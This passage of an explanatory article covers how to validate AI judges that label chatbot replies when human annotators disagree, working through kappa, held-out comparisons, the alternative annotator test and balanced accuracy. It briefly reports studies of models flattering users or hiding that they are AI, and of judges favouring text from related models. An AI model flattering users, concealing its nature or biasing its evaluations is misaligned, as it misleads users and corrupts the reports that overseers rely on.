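A 60% share describes the people who labelled the reply, and groups can differ in what they call safe, as the DICES conversations showed. Suppose 80 members of a panel of 100 come from one country and 20 from another, and 70% of the first group and 20% of the second call a reply harmful. The panel's share is 60%. If the chatbot's users come equally from both countries, weighting the two groups equally gives a share of 45%, so the majority would not call the reply harmful.

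A majority vote has the same weakness, but it is harder to see. A company that has stored each label with the annotator's country can reweight the votes, as in this example, or choose a jury, as Gordon and colleagues' moderators did. Neither method can represent the views of people who were never on the panel, and reweighting a group of two or three people magnifies their individual opinions.

Quality checks can also remove people whose views are rare. Aroyo and Welty label a worker low quality if the worker consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other worker. They leave the vaguest sentences out of the calculation so that workers aren't penalized for being assigned unclear ones. Even then, a worker who meets both criteria could be careless, or could be the only person on the panel from a community that the replies insult.

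### Decisions that need one answer

The company has to either show a reply or block it, and a distribution of labels doesn't determine which. A majority vote does, but it fixes the threshold at 50% whatever the consequences. Suppose showing a reply to someone who finds it harmful is four times as bad as withholding it from someone who doesn't. Blocking is then better whenever more than 20% of users would find the reply harmful, because the expected harms are equal at 20% (0.20 × 4 = 0.80 × 1). If withholding is instead four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. The company would then show the joke if it used the system that answered 0.60 and block it if it used the one that answered 0.95, even though the two systems are equally accurate against the majority label.

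Gordon and colleagues accept that no classifier can satisfy everybody and that somebody has to choose whose view prevails. They want that person to choose openly, by naming the jury, instead of leaving the choice to whoever labeled the data. A company that has kept every label, rather than only the majority label, can later change the jury or the threshold and recalculate its decisions without paying for new labels.

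## Testing an AI judge against annotators who disagree

The chatbot company can't pay people to label every reply, so it may want an AI judge to label most of them. First it needs to know whether the judge labels replies about as well as the company's annotators do.

### Agreement with a pooled label

The usual procedure is to have several people label a sample, combine their labels into one per item, and calculate the judge's agreement with the combined labels. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) did this for chatbot replies to messages describing delusions and hallucinations. Two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 replies, such as whether the reply validated a delusion. The kappa between them was 0.80. Where they disagreed, they reviewed the case together and settled on one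 label. Against these consensus labels, three AI judges had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, and a majority vote of several judges had a kappa of 0.74.

The best judge's 0.75 is close to the human 0.80, but this doesn't show that the judge is nearly as good as a person. The 0.80 compares one person's labels with another's, and both sets contain slips. Pooling removes many of the slips, so the judge is compared with more reliable labels than the people were.

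Suppose half of the replies are harmful, and each annotator labels 80% of them correctly, with independent mistakes. A majority vote of three such annotators is right about 90% of the time. The table shows the kappa that annotators and judges of different skill would get against each target.

| Who is labelling | Kappa with one annotator | Kappa with the majority of three annotators |
|---|---|---|
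| Another annotator, right 80% of the time | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| A judge that is right 75% of the time | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| A judge that is always right | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The usual comparison is between the judge's 0.40 and the annotators' 0.36. On these figures, the judge seems slightly better than the annotators, although it makes more mistakes than any of them.

The company can fix this by scoring the annotators against a pooled label too. With four annotators, it can hold out A, take the majority label of B, C and D, and score both A and the judge against it. It then repeats this, holding out B, C and D in turn, and averages the results. In the example, the annotators would average 0.48 and the judge 0.40, which correctly ranks the annotators above the judge.

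The company can also avoid pooling and compare the judge with each annotator separately. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three experts and 54 AI judges scored 1,994 answers against reference answers. Kappa between experts averaged 0.801. Four judges, which Han and colleagues call "super-consistent", agreed with the experts more closely than the experts agreed with one another. Even without pooling, a judge can do this if it makes fewer individual slips than the people do, like the perfect judge in the table. But Han and colleagues acknowledge that the higher agreement could also come from oversimplifying difficult cases. The highest of the four judges had a kappa of 0.813, and the spread the researchers used to decide what was exceptional came from only three pairs of experts.

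### Items on which annotators disagree

An overall figure can also hide where a judge fails. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) grouped items by how much the human annotators agreed. In one dataset, five people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers had Claude 3 Sonnet label each item 20 times and used its most common answer.

| Items | Share of items | Alpha among the annotators | Alpha between the judge and the human majority |
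|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five annotators agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge falls well short of people on items where every annotator gave the same answer. It seems to match people overall only because of the items annotators disagree on.

Elangovan and colleagues reproduced the effect with simulated annotators and a judge that labelled at random. When enough items were in dispute, the random judge appeared to agree with the human label better than the simulated annotators agreed with one another. If two annotators give a reply opposite labels, the random judge will always match one of them, so its agreement on that reply can't be lower than theirs.

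They also propose a measure for ratings that depend on perception, such as how coherent a summary is. It groups items by their median human rating and compares the distribution of all the human ratings in each group with the distribution of the judge's ratings. It does this with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and averages the results over the groups. In their example, the model Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.49 with the median human rating for coherence. A plot showed that it never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the median human rating was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. The measure can miss errors on single items. If all the people rate one summary 1 and the judge rates it 4, the group's distribution may barely change, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend also reporting agreement for each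 level of consensus.

### The study of three software benchmarks

Grouping items by disagreement still leaves the judge facing a pooled label within each group. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, therefore added the held-out comparison. They reanalysed three collections of human ratings of software material, using the AI judge that had done best in each original study:

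- 1,163 summaries of computer code, with three ratings each, for adequacy of content, conciseness and fluency. The judge was GPT-4-turbo.
- 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Six people rated how well each message said what had changed and why. The judge was GPT-4.
- 124 pieces of code that nine students rated for readability. The judge was Mistral Large.

Both gaps use Krippendorff's alpha for ordered labels, with the median as the pooled label. The raw gap is the annotators' alpha with one another minus the judge's alpha with the pooled label. The matched gap replaces the annotators' alpha with one another with the alpha between a held-out annotator and the median of the others. A positive gap means the annotators scored higher than the judge.

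| Material and criterion | Annotators with one another | Held-out annotator with the rest | Judge with the pooled label | Raw gap | Matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | +0.23 | +0.26 |
| Java summaries, conciseness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| Java summaries, fluency | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| Python summaries, content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
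| Python summaries, conciseness | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 | +0.18 | +0.22 |
| Python summaries, fluency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 | +0.09 | +0.15 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | +0.16 | +0.24 |
| Commit messages, why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.05 | +0.12 |

The judge is ahead on the last two rows in the raw comparison, but people are ahead on every row in the matched comparison. Their lead on readability in the matched comparison was not statistically significant.

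He and colleagues then looked at the items that people disputed most. They counted a summary as contested if its three ratings all differed, and a commit message as contested if its six ratings spanned two points or more. Only 3–12% of summaries were contested on any one criterion, but 45–50% of commit messages were.

| Contested items | Number | Annotators with one another | Held-out annotator with the rest | Judge with the pooled label | Raw gap | Matched gap |
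|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content | 23 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.42 | −0.43 |
| Python summaries, content | 68 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.41 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 180 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.15 | +0.09 | +0.20 |
| Commit messages, why | 200 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 | −0.24 | −0.06 |
| Readability | 9 | −0.02 | −0.40 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.48 |

On why a change was made, most of GPT-4's lead disappears once a person also faces a pooled label, and the remaining 0.06 is not significant. On the content of summaries, GPT-4-turbo's lead is large even after matching. (With only three ratings per summary, the held-out annotator faces the median of just two, so matching does little there.)

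The judge's lead on summaries also comes from how the contested summaries were chosen. A summary counts as contested because these annotators disagreed about it, so their agreement on it has to be low, whether the summary is ambiguous or an annotator made a mistake. The judge's ratings weren't used to choose the summaries, so the selection doesn't force its score down.

He and colleagues tested this by holding out one annotator, selecting the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and scoring the held-out annotator as if that person were the AI judge. The held-out annotator led by 0.48 on the Java summaries and 0.39 on the Python ones. GPT-4-turbo, scored on the same summaries against the same two people, led by only 0.26 and 0.30. Its lead on disputed summaries is therefore not evidence that it judges them better than people do.

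The commit messages had enough annotators for three to pick the contested messages and the other three to supply the human baseline. With this split, GPT-4's lead on the "why" question was 0.03. In a direct comparison with individual annotators, GPT-4 still had a small but significant lead of 0.07.

Selection also exaggerates the judge's failures on items where annotators agree. Annotators who agree unanimously have an alpha of 1 by definition, so no judge could beat them. When the other five annotators chose the clear commit messages, the held-out person's alpha fell to 0.93 for what had changed and 0.76 for why. GPT-4 was still significantly worse, so its shortfall on clear messages is real, but the unanimous rows in Elangovan and colleagues' table probably overstate the judge's shortfall.

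Newer judges didn't close the gap. He et al. tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with two methods that combine several AI agents, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury. None of the five beat the original judge in more than four of the nine comparisons. The three newer models scored 0.60 to 0.64 on why a change was made, against 0.75 for the much older GPT-4 and 0.78 for a held-out person. On readability, they scored 0.17 to 0.19, against 0.40 for a person. The main exceptions were the multi-agent methods, which both beat the human score on readability, at 0.52 and 0.46. CodeVisionary was also about level with people on conciseness.

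These results don't show that newer models are worse judges in general. He and colleagues reused the published prompts word for word, and different prompts might suit newer models better. The comparison also leaves out models released in September 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, a single score for comparing many judges. It takes the average distance between a judge's rating and each annotator's, then rescales it so that a random scorer gets 0 and a typical annotator gets 1. Each item is weighted by how much closer the annotators are to one another than random ratings would be to them, or by zero if they aren't closer. In their worked example, three people rate three items from 1 to 5, and random ratings are spread evenly over that range.

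| Human ratings | Average distance between annotators | Random rating's distance | Weight | Judge's rating and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4, distance 1 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4, distance 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | not counted |

The judge is 1 point closer than random on each of the two items that count, so its weighted improvement is 2.00 × 1 + 0.67 × 1 = 2.67. The annotators' weighted improvement is 2.00 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67 = 4.44. The judge's score is its improvement divided by the annotators', 2.67/4.44 = 0.60.

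A judge can score above 1 without having better judgment than a person. One that always gave the panel's median would do so whenever annotators disagreed, because the median is closer to the individual ratings than they are to one another. The weights also suit only some purposes. Contested commit messages made up half of the "why" data but received 17% of the weight, which makes sense if the company wants a judge for clear cases. If it wants to know how users' opinions vary, the score gives little weight to the most relevant replies.

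### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the held-out comparison into a yes-or-no decision about whether a judge can replace annotators. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. For yes-or-no labels, the test works as follows:

1. Leave out annotator A. For each reply, find the share of the other annotators who match A's label, and the share who match the judge's.
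2. Calculate the share of replies on which the judge does at least as well as A, and the share on which A does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than A's share minus a tolerance. If so, the judge wins against A.
4. Repeat for each annotator, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

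The tolerance accounts for the money and effort that the judge saves. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose that, over 100 replies, the judge does better than A on 10, A does better on 15, and they tie on 75. The judge's share is 0.85 and A's is 0.90, a gap of 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.05. The judge wins comfortably with the expert tolerance of 0.2, but it doesn't win with the crowd-worker tolerance of 0.1, because the gap is only one standard error below that limit. A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, so the company should decide before it sees the results how much worse it will accept.

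Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some prompting method. Results also varied within datasets. For images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. Most passing judges needed fewer than 100 items with a tolerance of 0.2, and typically twice as many with a tolerance of 0.1.

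When harm is rare, the basic test can pass a judge that never detects it. Suppose three annotators all mark the same five of 100 replies harmful, and the judge marks none harmful. The judge loses to each annotator on five replies and ties on 95. The gap of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the judge passes even with the strictest of the three tolerances. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for imbalanced labels. The company would need that version or a sample with many more harmful replies.

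The test also rewards agreement with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge for categorical labels always gives the panel's majority vote. If 60% of people find a joke harmful and 40% don't, this judge always labels it harmful. Calderon and colleagues also suggest a variant that takes minority opinions into account. If annotators disagree a lot, the comparison becomes noisy and a judge will rarely pass, which may be a sign that the instructions need work.

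*AltRA-Test* (2026) does not require the same people to label every item. It draws a few human labels for each item at random, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares the agreement of the mixed panel with that of the all-human panel. The judge passes if the mixed panel's agreement is not significantly worse by more than an allowed margin. About 100 items were often enough. Language models passed in about half of the real-world set-ups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

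### The choice of panel and judge

An AI judge's ratings can match those of one panel of annotators and be almost unrelated to those of another. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to judge summaries from SummEval. This collection contains 1,600 summaries, which 16 automatic systems produced from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The table gives ranges across these four qualities.

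| | Three experts | Five crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the judge and the panel's mean rating | 0.43 to 0.61 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Correlation between one member and the mean of the rest | 0.60 to 0.93 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Reliability of the panel's mean rating | 0.71 to 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.83 |
| Share of variance explained by which system wrote the summary | 18% to 34% | about 1% |

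The judge looks reasonably good when compared with the expert ratings and useless when compared with the crowd ratings. Random clicking by the crowd workers doesn't explain the gap, since they agreed well with one another. The judge's quality doesn't explain it either, because the experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. Narayanan also tried six sizes of the model. Average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, while correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06.

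The last row suggests how the panels differed. The crowd's ratings varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system that summarised it, so they would be little use for choosing the best system. Measuring reliability or correcting for noise can't reveal this, because each panel was consistent in its own way.

Narayanan does not identify the cause. The experts and the crowd were different people, and they also followed different procedures. In their second round, the experts could see one another's earlier scores, and their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71, much as agreement rose when annotators saw an AI judge's labels. Narayanan tested only one dataset and one family of models, and few datasets include separate ratings of the same items from two panels. Still, the company should name the panel whenever it reports a judge's agreement with "humans", and choose people whose judgment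 it wants to reproduce.

The choice of judge also matters. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* compares six AI judges' answers to the same six yes-or-no questions about two groups of chatbot replies. The first group has 300 replies that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The second has 56 replies to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the judges for the English replies, with raw agreement in brackets.

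| Question about the reply | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

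Some of the low values come from skewed labels, since almost no reply in the first group was a refusal. Skew doesn't explain the first row as easily. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the regulated advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges mostly labeled it safe. A majority vote of the six would override Haiku's labels but wouldn't settle whether its standard was better.

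The judges' labels also changed when a reply was reworded. Across ten paraphrases of the same reply, the alpha for a judge's own safety labels ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, depending on the judge, though part of this range again reflects skew. The study had no human labels, so it doesn't show which judge comes closest to human judgments. Agreement among the judges would not have shown this either, since models often make the same errors.

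Disagreement between judges matters less for ranking systems than for measuring a rate. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 26 language models encouraged unhealthy relationships with users, for example by flattering them or failing to disclose that they were AI. Replacing the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. If one judge is stricter than another by about the same amount for every model, the violation rates differ but the order stays the same. The chatbot company would therefore need to choose its judge much more carefully to publish the percentage of harmful replies than to compare two versions of its chatbot, provided the judge treats both versions alike.

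### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the best score a machine could achieve. *Rule Writing or Annotation* had seven annotators mark noun phrases in test sentences, and treated each person's agreement with the reference labels as effectively an upper bound for any system trained on that person's labels. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

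Richie, Grover and Tsui used a large set of simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (2022) to argue that agreement between annotators does not limit how well a model can perform. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), they showed that models can reach an F1 score of 67% where humans score 57%, but accepted that high performance tends to go with high agreement.

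The table at the start of this section shows how a judge can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time have a kappa of 0.36 with each other, but a perfect judge has a kappa of 0.60 with either of them because only the annotator makes mistakes. Spearman's formula puts the limit on the judge's score at the square root of 0.36, since the judge's reliability is 1. Pooling three annotators raises the limit to 0.79. A model trained on noisy labels may approach this limit if the errors are random, as in Reidsma and Carletta's simulations.

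A judge can also exceed human agreement by learning the habits of the people who labelled its data. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) found that, on one well-known dataset, models classifying recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal scored above the limit suggested by the usual agreement between doctors. A single team had labelled that dataset, so the models may have learned to reproduce that team's habits. If so, their scores are weak evidence of how other doctors would read the same recordings.

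When there is no correct answer, human disagreement limits how well a judge can score, but that limit can be higher than the agreement between two people. If 60% of people would call the joke harmful, a judge that always says "harmful" matches a random person 60% of the time, and no judge can do better on average. Two people chosen at random agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* describes the same limit for human and machine classifiers. If certainty about the labels falls to about 60%, everyone's expected accuracy is about 60%, and a score over 80% on 100 or more such items is nearly impossible. An expert and a novice may get similar scores, so a judge's good result on disputed replies shows little about its skill.

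### Balanced accuracy when reference labels exist

For some replies the company does have a reference label, for example where its policy plainly bans drug doses and a reply contains one. Kappa is then an indirect measure of a judge's accuracy. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that a judge should be chosen for its accuracy against the known answer, so there is no reason to correct for chance agreement. Kappa also falls as harmful replies become rarer, even if the annotators' skill stays the same.

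Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it doesn't depend on how common harm is. An annotator with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 has a balanced accuracy of 0.925 at any prevalence. Balanced accuracy contains the same information as Youden's J, an older statistic from medical testing that equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one.

Collot and colleagues derive the case for J from what the judge does to a harm rate. If the false alarm rate is one minus specificity, then:

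measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

When the true rate changes, the measured rate therefore changes by J times as much. The paper gives an example of two judges tested on 1,000 items, 83 of which were violations. The kappas below follow from the counts in that example.

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
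| False alarms | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The second judge has higher accuracy and kappa, but it misses almost half of the violations. If an update cut the true harm rate from 10% to 8%, the measured rate would fall from 20.6% to 19.4% with the first judge and from 12.4% to 11.5% with the second. The first judge captures more of the 2-point fall, though both overstate the harm rate.

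In 100,000 simulated comparisons of three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for the judge with the highest accuracy and 62% for the judge with the highest F1. The simulation didn't include kappa.

The argument is weaker for rare harms. False alarms add random variation to the measured rate, which makes a real change harder to detect, and J doesn't account for this. If about 1% of replies are harmful, the second judge in the table would need roughly 10% fewer replies than the first to detect a given change, despite its lower J. The simulation drew violation rates evenly between 1% and 50%, so it provides little evidence about harms that rare. Collot and colleagues also advise looking at the two error rates separately, because a safety team may care more about catching violations than about avoiding false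 alarms.

The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every system it evaluates. Some AI judges favour text from related models, so the company should measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately on replies from the old and new versions of its chatbot. It should also calculate them only on replies for which the policy makes the correct label clear. Using the majority vote as the reference for a disputed joke would count the judge as wrong whenever it gave the minority's label.
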